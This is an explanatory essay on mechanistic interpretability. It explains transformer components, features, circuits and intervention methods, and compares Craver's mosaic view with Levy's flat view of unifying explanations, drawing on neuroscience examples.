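# Explaining neural networks: mechanisms joined across levels, or patterns that recur

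## Neural networks, their parts, and two ways to unify explanations

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output through a long series of simple numerical operations. The numbers that govern these operations are called weights. During training, an automatic procedure adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs are close to the desired ones. Engineers choose how a network learns but not the method it ends up using, so they may have a network that adds numbers correctly without knowing how it adds them. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to describe these methods by studying the computation inside the network as well as its inputs and outputs.

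Some researchers study single neurons in a network, while others study groups of neurons or much larger pieces. Most of the resulting explanations are partial, and many cover only one behaviour of one network. Philosophers of neuroscience have argued over how such explanations of the brain could add up to a science, and two of their answers, the mosaic view and the flat view, also apply to artificial networks. Both views depend on what counts as a part of a network.

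### The parts of a transformer

Much of the recent work concerns the transformer, the kind of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer that models language takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token. It first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers learned for that token during training. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a large model from 2020, has 96), and a final step converts the last vector into a score for every possible next token.

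A layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. In "the cat slept because it was tired", a head might carry information from the position of "cat" to the position of "it". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) that a head performs two separable operations. One set of weights determines which positions the information comes from, and another determines what information moves and in what form it arrives.

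An MLP block consists of neurons and processes each position separately. A neuron multiplies each number in its input vector by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function, which in the simplest case replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention heads mainly route and combine information across positions, while MLP blocks often transform it or retrieve stored facts.

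Heads and MLP blocks, which together make up the network's components, communicate through a running total called the residual stream. There is one such total for each position in the text. Every component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so that after $L$ layers the vector at a given position is

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_{r} a_{k,r} + m_k\Big)$$

where $h_0$ is the vector the token started with, $a_{k,r}$ is the output of head $r$ in layer $k$, and $m_k$ is the output of that layer's MLP block. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which researchers usually fold into the neighbouring weights.)

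This additive form makes transformers easier to analyze because a researcher can ask what each term contributed to the total. However, a component in layer 10 takes its input from a sum that includes everything layers 1 to 9 added, so deleting an early term also changes later ones.

The stream also has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons using it. Elhage and colleagues put its size at hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. A single MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a fifty-layer model, the earlier layers together have a hundred times as many. The individual coordinates of the stream have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a network that behaves identically. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, however,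 which gives some reason to hope that a single neuron means something by itself.

### Features and superposition

A single neuron sometimes responds to a recognizable property of the input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. The presence of such a curve is a feature, which means a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations and measure its strength by how far the activation vector extends in that direction. The axis of a single neuron is one of many possible directions.

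Interpretability papers use the word "feature" loosely. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that it sometimes means a property in the world, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge, and sometimes the thing inside the network that represents that property. Philosophers call the first the content of a representation and the second its vehicle. Here, a feature is the content, and the direction is its vehicle. Neurons and heads are parts of the architecture, whereas a feature is, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a hypothesis about the variables that the model uses.

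Many neurons do not correspond to any one feature. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues checked whether these shared some subtle quality by generating images that excite the neuron as much as possible. The images showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common theme. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make a network's wiring hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 relations between meanings.

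The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. In Olah and colleagues' example, again from InceptionV1, one layer contains a neuron that detects cars and little else, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This saves neurons and causes little confusion as long as cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for every feature to have its own, so finding them does not prove that superposition is the cause.

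If features overlap in this way, looking at neurons one by one will miss them. To find them, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to rewrite the first network's activations as sums of a few learned features. Training penalises inaccurate reconstruction and the use of many features at once. For instance, an SAE might rewrite the thousand numbers in the activation vector at the word "Paris" as the sum of twenty directions from a dictionary of sixteen thousand, where one of the twenty is active mainly on the names of French cities. A person or another model then labels each direction by inspecting the texts on which it is most active.

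### Circuits and interventions

A list of features or neurons does not explain how a network does anything. To explain a behaviour, researchers look for a circuit, a subgraph of the network's units and connections that they believe produces it. The car detector in InceptionV1 is part of a simple circuit. Its weights connect it to window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and wheel detectors in the lower part, so it responds when windows sit above wheels.

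Barez and colleagues distinguish two lines of work on circuits. In one, researchers look for the smallest set of heads and MLP blocks that reproduces a behaviour over a whole dataset of prompts. In the other, they trace how learned features interact to produce the answer to a single prompt. Both groups call the result a circuit, but the two kinds differ in grain, the size of the units in the description, and in how much of the model's behaviour they cover. Comparing two such circuits is therefore a small version of the problem of joining explanations.

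Researchers test whether a unit matters by intervening on it. Ablation removes a unit's activation, commonly by setting it to zero or to its average value. If a model stops closing brackets correctly when one head is ablated, that head contributed to closing brackets. Patching replaces a unit's activation with its activation on another input. Suppose a model answers "3 + 4 =" with 7 and "5 + 4 =" with 9. A researcher runs the second prompt, saves one head's output, and inserts it while the model processes the first prompt. If the answer changes from 7 to 9, the head's output carried information about the first number.

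These tests are causal, so they provide stronger evidence than showing that a researcher can read information off the activations. But Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish a unit's causal relevance from its causal role. An ablation can establish that a head matters for addition without establishing what it does. The head could move a digit, signal that the task is arithmetic, or supply something that a later component needs. Later components also sometimes compensate for part of what an ablation removes, by an amount that varies from input to input, so a small effect does not show that the unit was doing nothing.

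The result of patching also depends on the experimenter's choices. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies patching to models reading computer code, lists the pair of prompts, the size of the patched unit and the measure of success among the factors that can change the outcome. The size of the unit is the troublesome choice here, because a team that patches whole heads will get an explanation in terms of heads. Hu and colleagues warn that researchers tend to assume a behaviour is organised at whatever scale their method gave promising results. They propose treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test.

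### Three claims from 2020

Current circuit research goes back to *Zoom In*, which Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, published in the online journal *Distill*. In 1839 Theodor Schwann made three claims about cells, two of which survive in modern biology and one of which was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues followed his example with three claims about neural networks, which they called "deliberately speculative". The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously. The third, universality, is that analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks.

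They had much better evidence for the first two claims than for the third. They gave seven arguments for the curve detectors, including that rotating an image of a curve makes one detector gradually stop firing as the next in the family starts. They also set the weights of a small circuit by hand, according to their account of the detectors, and got units that behaved much like the originals. Most of this evidence supports the claims for one well-behaved family of early neurons in one vision model, and polysemantic neurons were already a problem for extending the claims further.

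Olah and colleagues described their evidence for universality as anecdotal. Curve detectors and one other simple kind of feature had turned up in several vision networks, including InceptionV1, AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, but nobody had yet compared circuits across models systematically. They thought that if universality held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and reuse it from model to model. If it mostly failed, researchers would have to focus on a handful of important networks and hope that these stopped changing every year.

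The universality claim now has two versions. The weak version is that networks converge on the same algorithms or computational patterns, even if they encode them differently, and the strong version is that their internal representations converge. Barez and colleagues, who draw this distinction, judge the weak version better supported. Later sections test all three of the 2020 claims against newer evidence.

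In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues also describe abstract arrangements that recur in different circuits. They call these motifs, a term borrowed from systems biology. In one motif, a network detects two cases separately and then merges them, as InceptionV1 does with left-facing and right-facing dog heads. *Zoom In* suggests that studying motifs might matter more in the long run than studying individual circuits. This suggestion bears on the unity of explanations more directly than any of the paper's three claims.

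### One behaviour and three explanations

Suppose that a language model reliably answers "27 + 48 =" with 75, and that three teams set out to explain how. The first examines neurons and finds some in the later MLP blocks that each raise the score of a particular set of answers. The second trains an SAE and finds features for the rough size of the sum and for its last digit. The third patches attention heads and finds a few that carry the two numbers to the position where the answer has to appear. (The teams are invented; real studies of addition come later.)

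The three accounts are compatible, but the components they describe do not form a single hierarchy from small to large. The neurons are inside MLP blocks, and the heads work alongside those blocks, so the neurons are not parts of the heads. A feature may be spread over many neurons, and its direction in the residual stream may be a sum of contributions from both heads and MLP blocks.

One way to unify these explanations is to combine them into a single account of the calculation. Perhaps the heads deliver the numbers, the features represent the intermediate results, and the neurons turn those results into an answer. This combined account makes predictions that none of the teams could have made alone. For instance, ablating the heads should disrupt the features for size and last digit, and the neurons should then favour the wrong answers. The other way is to set aside the details of this calculation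 and ask whether its general pattern, computing a rough estimate and an exact digit separately and then combining them, also appears when the model subtracts or works out dates, or when a different model adds.

The first way to unify explanations follows the mosaic view, which the philosopher Carl Craver developed for neuroscience. On this view, a science is unified when different fields and methods add constraints on the same multilevel mechanism. A mechanism is a set of organised parts whose interactions produce a phenomenon, and each finding about it is like a tile that limits what the neighbouring tiles can look like.

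The second course follows the flat view, which the philosopher Arnon Levy set out in *The unity of neuroscience* (2016). On this view, a science is unified when a few causal patterns explain many phenomena, whatever their scale. A finding about addition then contributes most to unity if it reveals a recurrent explanatory pattern, meaning a causal structure, computation or design principle that explains several different phenomena.

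The flat view resembles the universality claim, but universality concerns what different networks share. A pattern that recurred across twenty tasks inside a single network would support the flat view even if no other network had it.

Levy holds that the two views are compatible. The mechanism for addition, for example, might be both a well-fitted mosaic and one instance of a pattern found in many other places. The dispute is over what the evidence allows and what researchers should aim for, since working out one mechanism in full leaves less time for comparisons. Either aim could fail. The three accounts of addition might describe separate processes that happen to run in the same model, and a pattern might seem to recur only because its description is vague. Hu and colleagues cite work in which a circuit's algorithm stayed much the same across training and model size while the components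 that carried it out changed. In such a case the pattern carries over to the next model, but researchers have to identify the mechanism's parts again.

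## Philosophical argument: levels of mechanism and the mosaic view

Craver's mosaic view and Levy's flat view replace an older account of how the sciences fit together, which Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam set out in *Unity of Science as a Working Hypothesis* (1958). They sorted things into six levels: elementary particles, atoms, molecules, cells, organisms and societies. Things at each higher level are made of things from the level below, and each level has its own science, from particle physics at the bottom to the social sciences at the top. On this account, science becomes unified as researchers reduce each science to the one beneath it, using the lower theory to explain whatever the higher one describes.

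The levels make the reductions more believable. Reducing psychology directly to physics is implausible, as Markus Eronen points out in *Levels of Organization* (2015), but reducing it in shorter steps, first to biology, then chemistry, then physics, looks more feasible. The levels have to determine the order of these steps, though. If a brain region had no definite level, nobody could say which science should explain it next.

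### Four requirements on levels

In *The unity of neuroscience*, Levy sets four requirements that levels must meet to support this kind of unity. They must be comprehensive, so that everything the science studies has a place at some level. They must have scientific significance, meaning that researchers can learn something useful about a thing from its level. They must be distinct instead of shading into one another, and run in order from lower to higher. Levy considers size, structure and composition as ways to define levels in the brain, and concludes that each fails.

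Craver, in *Levels* (2015), also rejects the layered picture. Things can be ordered by size, but size is continuous, so any boundary between two levels is arbitrary unless things cluster at certain sizes. The philosopher William Wimsatt conjectured that they do, and that a graph of things' regularity and predictability against their size would show a series of peaks, with a high one at single atoms and lower, broader ones at larger sizes. Craver replies that nobody has tested this, and that things of very different sizes affect each other all the time. For example, planets attract molecules into their atmospheres, and a five-millimetre louse attaches itself to a thirteen-metre whale.

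Grouping things into levels by their structure leaves gaps. The visual cortex has an arrangement of receptive fields (the areas of the visual scene its cells respond to) that, as far as Craver knows, has no counterpart in the amygdala. A level made up of such arrangements would therefore leave out much of the brain.

Composition looks more promising, but it ranks two things only when one is part of the other, and most pairs of things are not related that way. Some familiar objects are also hard to place. A synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another, consists of a piece of one cell, a piece of another and the gap between them. It is not a cell, is not made of whole cells and is not part of any single cell, so it has no obvious place at, above or below the level of cells.

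Levy wrote before the first transformer existed, so applying his requirements to neurons, heads, layers and features goes beyond his argument. Ordering these parts by size is again misleading. In GPT-3, a neuron has about 25,000 weights and an attention head has about 6.3 million, roughly 256 times as many, but the head contains none of those neurons. Heads and MLP blocks are parts of layers, but heads, neurons and features do not form a single part-whole hierarchy, as the three accounts of addition showed.

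The other requirements are also hard to meet. A scheme of neurons, heads and layers is not comprehensive, because it leaves out the residual stream, which runs through every layer without belonging to any of them. A feature whose direction lies along one neuron's axis would belong to two supposedly distinct levels. The scientific significance of a layer is doubtful, since engineers fix the number of layers before training and nothing forces the network to do one step of a calculation in each. Transformers have parts within parts, but these do not form the kind of levels that Oppenheim and Putnam needed.

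### Levels inside one mechanism

Craver's alternative keeps the word "level" and gives up the idea that levels extend across the whole of nature. Suppose that a system $S$ does something, $\psi$, and that $X$ is an entity with an activity of its own, $\varphi$. Craver holds that $X$'s $\varphi$-ing is at a lower mechanistic level than $S$'s $\psi$-ing if and only if $X$'s $\varphi$-ing is a component in $S$'s $\psi$-ing. A component, here, is a part that falls within the larger activity in space and time and is also relevant to it. (Craver's components can be of any kind, not only heads and MLP blocks.)

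The condition of relevance matters because not every part of a thing helps explain what it does. One could divide a dog into a front quarter, a hindquarter and two slices in between, but those parts would not help explain how the dog runs. Craver also uses relevance to answer a puzzle about parts of parts. Eric is part of a pool team and his hair is part of him, but his hair is not part of the team. The puzzle goes away if one starts from an activity, such as winning the match. Eric's shot contributes to the victory and the contraction of his arm muscles contributes to the shot, but his hair contributes to neither. It follows that a brain or a neural network has mechanisms only for the particular things it does, and no single mechanism of the whole.

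Mechanisms also differ from aggregates, whose properties are sums of the properties of their parts. If someone rearranged all the cells of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, its mass would stay the same, but it could no longer process information. The residual stream is a running sum, which is convenient for accounting, but the process that produces it depends heavily on how the components are organised. An aggregate changes linearly as parts are added or removed, and stays the same when they are reordered. The stream fails both tests, because deleting an early head changes what later components add, and swapping two layers usually changes the result.

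Craver defines levels relative to one mechanism, so unrelated things cannot be ranked by level. A cell in the hippocampus is at a lower level than the hippocampal activity it contributes to, but it is not at a lower level than a kidney, even though kidneys are organs and organs contain cells. The same would hold inside a transformer. A head that helps to add numbers but plays no part in closing brackets would be one level below addition and would have no level relative to closing brackets.

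This definition can also cover features, even though they lack the neat boundaries of heads, because Craver does not require such boundaries. He counts the synapse as one object because its pieces work together to transmit a signal. A feature could qualify on the same grounds if its activation made a difference to the behaviour under study. Experiments are needed to establish whether a given SAE direction does so.

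The drawback of this flexibility is a weak notion of being at the *same* level. Two components of one mechanism share a level whenever neither is a component of the other. The philosopher Lindley Darden pointed out to Craver an odd consequence of this, which a transformer illustrates. Suppose a head and an MLP block both contribute to addition, and one neuron in the block contributes through it. The head is then at the same level as both the block and the neuron, although the block and the neuron are at different levels. Craver accepts this. He thinks that being at the same level has no significance in his account, and that the consequence looks like a problem only to people who still expect levels to form layers.

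### Testing whether a part belongs to a mechanism

Craver looked at how neuroscientists find out which parts are relevant. His test, mutual manipulability, has three conditions. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, by Craver, Glennan and Povich, restates them: $X$ is part of $S$; some change to $X$'s $\varphi$-ing changes $S$'s $\psi$-ing; and some change to $S$'s $\psi$-ing changes $X$'s $\varphi$-ing. Together these are meant to be sufficient for relevance. The paper's running example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs up when something touches its head. Touch-sensitive neurons count as components of this reaction if interfering with them disrupts the retreat and touching the head makes them fire.

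Craver (2002), in *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory*, explains why experimenting in only one direction between levels is not enough. In top-down experiments, researchers engage the whole system in a task and record from one of its parts. For example, in 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from the hippocampus of rats moving through a maze and found neurons that fired in bursts whenever the rat entered a particular place while facing a particular way. But the firing of these "place cells" and the rat's ability to navigate could both be effects of a third thing, in which case the cells would be incidental to navigation. Bottom-up experiments address this problem by changing a part and observing the whole system. Researchers can damage or block the part (interference experiments) or boost it (additive experiments).

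Bottom-up experiments can also mislead about which parts count as components. Stopping a rat's heart would certainly stop the rat from learning a maze, but few people would call the heart a component of spatial memory. It helps to know that the hippocampus responds in a detailed way to where the rat is, while the heart beats the same way whichever corridor the rat chooses.

Ablation is an interference experiment. Interpretability researchers who ablate a head and report that the model now adds badly have satisfied the second condition but have not tested the third. Removing a head that keeps activations in a normal range, for instance, might damage every task, just as stopping the heart would. The third condition is easy to test in a network, since researchers can change the prompt and record every head at once. But almost every head will change at least slightly, so they also need to check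 whether a head's output tracks something specific, such as the size of the numbers.

Patching comes closer to testing both directions. A researcher saves a head's output from one prompt and inserts it into the run on another. The saved output shows how the head responds when the task changes, and the insertion shows how the answer responds when the head's output changes. Papers usually report only the second effect, but a careful patching study contains evidence of both.

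Craver's critics have argued that the top-down half of the test makes no sense. The test borrows the philosopher James Woodward's ideal intervention, which changes a cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Michael Baumgartner, Alexander Gebharter and Lorenzo Casini object that one cannot intervene in this way on a whole with respect to its own parts, because changing the whole already involves changing some parts. The two are therefore not separate things that could be cause and effect. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, raises the related worry that ideal interventions were designed for causal relations, while models of mechanisms also contain non-causal ones.

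Craver agrees that wholes do not cause their parts to act. He borrows an example from the philosopher David Lewis: speaking a whole sentence does not cause you to speak its first half. Craver and colleagues respond by redescribing the experiments. They treat the phenomenon as a process that starts with an input (the tap on the worm's head) and ends with an output (the worm's retreat). Top-down experiments manipulate the input, which comes before the components and can cause changes in them without paradox. A component is then something that lies causally between the input and the output. Craver and colleagues also add a matching condition, roughly that the change researchers impose on a component should correspond to the change they see in it when the process runs normally.

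This revised version suits neural networks well, because a language model's input and output are exactly defined. The matching condition also gives a reason to prefer patching to the crudest form of ablation, which sets an activation to zero. A patched activation is one that the head produced on another prompt, whereas a zeroed one may put the model in a state that no prompt would cause.

Two problems remain. Nearly everything in a transformer lies on some path from prompt to answer, so lying on such a path distinguishes few parts unless researchers also specify how large a difference a part must make, and to what. Craver and his colleagues also offer their criterion as sufficient rather than necessary, so a part that fails it may still be a component. For example, a head may be a component even if ablating it changes little, because later heads can compensate for its loss.

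### How findings constrain one another

In *Beyond reduction* (2005), Craver argues that fields integrate their research by constraining a shared mechanism rather than by reducing one theory to another. A constraint is any finding that rules out some of the ways the mechanism might work, for example by showing where a component is, how fast it acts or what it responds to.

His main example is spatial memory. Craver describes four levels in it, which he expects later research to revise.

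| Level | What researchers study | Typical methods |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of the organism | Learning, remembering and navigating | Mazes and tests of recognition or avoidance |
| Computation in the hippocampus | The forming of a spatial map | Removal of tissue, brain imaging, recording from many cells |
| Electrical activity at synapses | Signalling between neurons and lasting changes in its strength | Electrodes and drugs |
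| Molecules | Receptors, transmitters and ions | Biochemistry and molecular biology |

One can follow the constraints from the top down. Removing the hippocampus causes severe memory deficits in humans and other animals, so researchers know where to look but not what happens there. The preferred locations of place cells overlap and cover the animal's surroundings, so the hippocampus could serve as a map. Researchers recording from 70 to 150 cells at once could predict the path a rat had taken. Any account of the synapses in this region therefore has to explain how they could store something like a map of a new place.

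In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that memories form when a synapse becomes stronger because the neurons on both sides of it are active together. Something similar, called long-term potentiation (LTP), happens in the hippocampus, where stimulation leaves a synapse more effective than before. Hebb's idea requires something that can detect two events at once, and a molecule called the NMDA receptor seems to fit. It opens a channel when the first neuron releases the transmitter glutamate, but magnesium ions block the channel unless the second neuron is already active. Calcium can enter the second neuron and start the chemical changes that strengthen the synapse only when both conditions hold.

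The NMDA receptor thus meets a requirement from a theory about learning and makes that theory more specific. In Craver's terms, researchers "look up" from LTP to find the larger mechanism it contributes to, and "look down" to find the molecules that explain it.

Experiments in 1996 tied the levels together more directly. Several American laboratories bred mice that lacked a gene for part of the NMDA receptor in only one region of the hippocampus, then took measurements at each of the four levels. As the theory predicted, this single molecular change had effects at every level. The mice lacked LTP at the affected synapses, their place cells were less precise, and they were worse at learning their way around.

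Even so, Craver calls the whole account a sketch. When he wrote, researchers still disagreed about how LTP works, and one of them complained that the controversy was becoming a "Long Term Tar Pit". The mosaic view allows for such gaps. The molecular evidence could count without anyone deriving a theory of learning from a theory of ion channels, and researchers can fill in one part of the picture before the rest is finished. The resulting unity is a collection of local successes, each about one phenomenon.

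The invented teams from the previous section could constrain one another's accounts of "27 + 48 =" in the same way. Suppose the SAE team finds features for the size of the sum in layer 8, at the position where the answer appears, but the team studying heads reports that the numbers reach that position only in layer 12. Then at least one account is wrong or incomplete. The second team may have missed an earlier set of heads, or the SAE team's features may track something other than the size of the sum.

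### Objections to mechanistic levels

Eronen argues that Craver's account of levels has fundamental problems of its own, beyond those in Oppenheim and Putnam's version. He thinks philosophers can achieve what they wanted from levels with two better-defined notions, scale (how big something is or how fast it happens) and composition (what it is made of). If we cannot use mechanistic levels to determine when two things are at the same level, it is fair to question whether they should be called levels.

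Angela Potochnik and Brian McGill reached a similar conclusion from ecology in *The Limitations of Hierarchical Organization* (2012). They argue that organisms, populations, communities and ecosystems do not form a neat hierarchy in which each layer is composed of the one below, though ecologists often talk as if they do. They also argue that philosophers have drawn conclusions about causes and explanations that this hierarchy cannot support. They recommend studying causal processes at different scales without assuming that the scales fall into discrete levels.

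Craver answered critics of this kind in a 2022 conference talk, *Defending Levels*. He grants that people slide from one meaning of "level" to another, but he thinks abandoning levels is an over-reaction. He would rather ask anyone who uses the word three questions: what things are being ranked, what makes one higher than another, and what puts two at the same level. The answers differ between explaining a phenomenon by its parts, describing one system from several points of view, and grouping scientists by the size of what they study. He doubts that the last of these, which he calls Feynman levels, is scientifically useful.

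The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Craver has already dropped the universal layers that Potochnik and McGill attack. His mechanistic levels amount to composition plus relevance, which is close to half of what Eronen wants to keep. The mosaic view would lose little if its supporters stopped saying "level" and spoke only of components and the mechanisms they belong to. But it does need the claim that systems have components that experiments can show to be relevant.

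Daniel Weiskopf objects to that claim in *Models and Mechanisms in Psychological Explanation* (2011). He argues that psychologists' models can explain abilities such as recognising objects even if the parts of the model do not correspond to parts of the brain. A model might have separate boxes for storing examples and for comparing them with a new object, while the brain uses the same tissue for both. If such models are good explanations, then some explanations in the science of the mind do not belong to a mechanistic mosaic.

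Craver is more critical of models that only divide a task into subtasks. They describe how a mechanism might work, and neuroscientists sometimes dismiss them as "boxology". To explain how the system actually works, the boxes must correspond to real entities and activities. The strength of this reply depends on what counts as corresponding. If a box can match an activity spread over the whole brain, most of Weiskopf's examples could be mechanistic after all, but then the requirement rules out very little. Requiring each box to match a definite region would rule out more, possibly including successful psychological models. The same choice arises when a neural network adds numbers as if it had separate routines for rough size and last digit, but neither routine has its own set of neurons. Causal abstraction, a formal way of matching a simple model to a detailed one, lets researchers state this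 question more exactly.

Levy accepts that Craver's view avoids the trouble with universal levels, but thinks it requires too little. Researchers could complete a mosaic for addition and another for closing brackets without learning anything that connects the two, and he wants unity in science to include such connections where they exist.

### Marr's three levels

Much of the discussion of levels in AI draws on the neuroscientist David Marr rather than Craver. In *Vision* (1982), Marr distinguished three levels at which to study a system that processes information. At the computational level, researchers ask what the system computes and why. At the algorithmic level, they ask how it represents its inputs and outputs and what procedure it uses to turn one into the other. At the implementation level, they ask how the physical system carries out that procedure.

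These are different kinds of questions about one system, and their answers are not related as parts to wholes. Craver notes that an algorithm is not located inside the computation it performs the way a receptor is located inside a synapse. The hardware carries out the algorithm, which in the right setting carries out the computation. The setting matters because one procedure can serve different purposes. For example, a device that subtracts will divide if its inputs and outputs are logarithms, since $\log(a/b) = \log a - \log b$.

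One can therefore ask all three of Marr's questions at every mechanistic level. A language model that adds two numbers computes their sum, with an algorithm that might use their rough sizes and last digits, implemented in weights and activations. Similarly, one attention head in the model may find which earlier token holds the first number (computation) by comparing vectors (algorithm), using particular weight matrices (implementation). Assigning neurons to implementation and whole circuits to the algorithm confuses Marr's levels with mechanistic levels, because a circuit of heads is as much a part of the implementation as a neuron is.

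Answers to all three of Marr's questions about one model do not make a mosaic either, unless they restrict one another. For example, if the algorithm needs the last digits of both numbers, the implementation must get that information to the right position.

### Proposals for neural networks

Several researchers have recommended mechanistic or multilevel explanation for AI. The closest to Craver are the philosophers Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They argue that most attempts to explain AI systems divide the problem into small pieces without showing how a trained system works as a whole, which people need to know to judge whether it is safe. They ask researchers to coordinate their methods as life scientists do, so that different experiments help reveal one functional organisation. They are therefore asking for mosaics, which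 requires more than finding additional circuits.

Marcin Rabiza makes a more procedural proposal for explainable AI (XAI) in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024). He asks researchers to break a network into functionally relevant components, locate the functions in them, and put the components back together to show how they jointly produce the behaviour. The components could be neurons, layers, circuits or patterns of activation, so the proposal leaves open which division is right. The last step deserves the most attention, because a list of important heads can be mistaken for an explanation when nobody has checked that those heads are enough to produce the behaviour.

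Two other proposals come from researchers who work with brains as well as networks. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues observe that critics of interpretability raise problems that cognitive neuroscientists have faced for decades. They ask the field to adopt an explicit framework for building mechanistic explanations and to borrow strategies that have worked in neuroscience. In *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), He, Achterberg and colleagues sort tools by Marr's levels and argue that researchers need different tools for behaviour, for algorithms and representations, and for implementation. Sorting tools this way helps a team see which questions it has neglected, but it doesn't show whether a feature found with one tool is a component of a circuit found with another.

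Williams and colleagues ask for philosophers to be continuing partners in interpretability research. They treat how to decompose a network as an open problem that philosophers of science can help with. On Craver's account, researchers start from a phenomenon and count as parts only what makes a difference to it. This offers some guidance, but several divisions of the same network might pass that test, and the account alone gives no way to choose among them.

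## Philosophical argument: unification by recurrent explanatory patterns

In *The unity of neuroscience*, Levy calls the mosaic ideal too minimal because it requires scientists to cooperate but not to share any theoretical content. The biochemists, electrophysiologists and psychologists who study spatial memory could complete their mosaic without sharing any principles with one another, or with people who study breathing or vision. Levy thinks neuroscientists should aim for more if they can.

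He calls his alternative "flat" because it does not rely on levels. He takes his candidates for recurrent patterns from theoretical neuroscience, where researchers had proposed recurring forms of wiring (network motifs), operations (canonical neural computations) and solutions to the problems that all nervous systems face (design principles).

### Feed-forward loops

A network motif is a small wiring pattern that occurs much more often in a network than it would if the connections were shuffled at random. In 2002, the systems biologist Uri Alon and his colleagues reported that one motif, the feed-forward loop, was unusually common in the networks that control genes in bacteria and yeast, and in the nervous system of *C. elegans*.

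In a feed-forward loop, X acts on Z both directly and through Y. Suppose that X excites both Y and Z, but Y inhibits Z and turns on two time steps after X does. Z is on at a given step if, one step earlier, X was on and Y was off. If X turns on at step 1 and stays on, the loop behaves as follows.

| Time step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | off | on | on | on | on | on |
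| Y | off | off | off | on | on | on |
| Z | off | off | on | on | off | off |

Z turns on at step 2, before Y acts, and Y turns it off at step 4. The loop has turned a lasting signal into a pulse, and Y's delay determines the pulse's length. Without Y, Z would stay on for as long as X did.

Nerve fibres entering the cortex often form a loop like this. They excite a cell directly and also excite an inhibitory neighbour, which shuts the cell down a few milliseconds later. The cell therefore responds mainly to inputs that arrive close together. In a bacterium, X, Y and Z are genes and their protein products, and the pulse may last for many minutes. The same explanation of the pulse applies in both cases, which is the sort of unity Levy seeks.

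### Divisive normalisation

A canonical neural computation is an operation that nervous systems apply repeatedly to different kinds of input. In the best-known candidate, divisive normalisation, a circuit divides each neuron's input by the combined activity of a pool of neurons:

$$R_j = \gamma\,\frac{D_j^{\,n}}{\sigma^n + \sum_k D_k^{\,n}}$$

Here $R_j$ is the response of neuron $j$, $D_j$ is the input driving it, and the sum runs over every neuron in the pool, including $j$. The constant $\gamma$ sets the highest possible response, $\sigma$ determines how strong the input must be before responses level off, and $n$ controls how sharply responses differ between stronger and weaker inputs.

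Take a pool of two neurons with $\gamma = 100$, $\sigma = 1$ and $n = 2$.

| Inputs ($D_1$, $D_2$) | Response of neuron 1 | Response of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 81.8 | 9.1 |
| 6, 2 | 87.8 | 9.8 |
| 30, 10 | 89.9 | 10.0 |
| 3, 3 | 47.4 | 47.4 |

In the first three rows the inputs grow tenfold, but the responses hardly change and keep a ratio of nine to one. A visual system that works this way could recognise the same pattern in dim and bright light. In the last row, neuron 1 has the same input as in the first, yet its response falls from 82 to 47 because its neighbour is more active.

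In 2012, Matteo Carandini and David Heeger argued that normalisation is a canonical computation, using examples from the fruit fly's sense of smell, the retina, the visual cortex and the effects of attention. Researchers might previously have explained the levelling-off of responses and the suppression by neighbouring neurons separately in each system, but one equation now covers both effects in all of them.

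### Sparse codes

Design principles explain why many nervous systems share the same features by identifying constraints they all face. Levy's example is "sparsify", a principle from Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin's book *Principles of Neural Design* (2015). Roughly, it means representing information with few active neurons, because neurons use energy when they signal.

Imagine an animal that has to distinguish 256 smells. Eight neurons would be enough if any combination of them could be active, since $2^8 = 256$, but on average four would be active at once. With 24 neurons, two active at a time would suffice, because there are 276 ways to choose a pair. With 256 neurons, each smell could have its own. If it costs one unit of energy to keep a neuron alive and another 20 when it is active, the totals are 88, 64 and 276 units. The moderately sparse code is the cheapest of the three, and the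 best degree of sparseness depends on the relative costs. (The numbers are invented to show the trade-off.)

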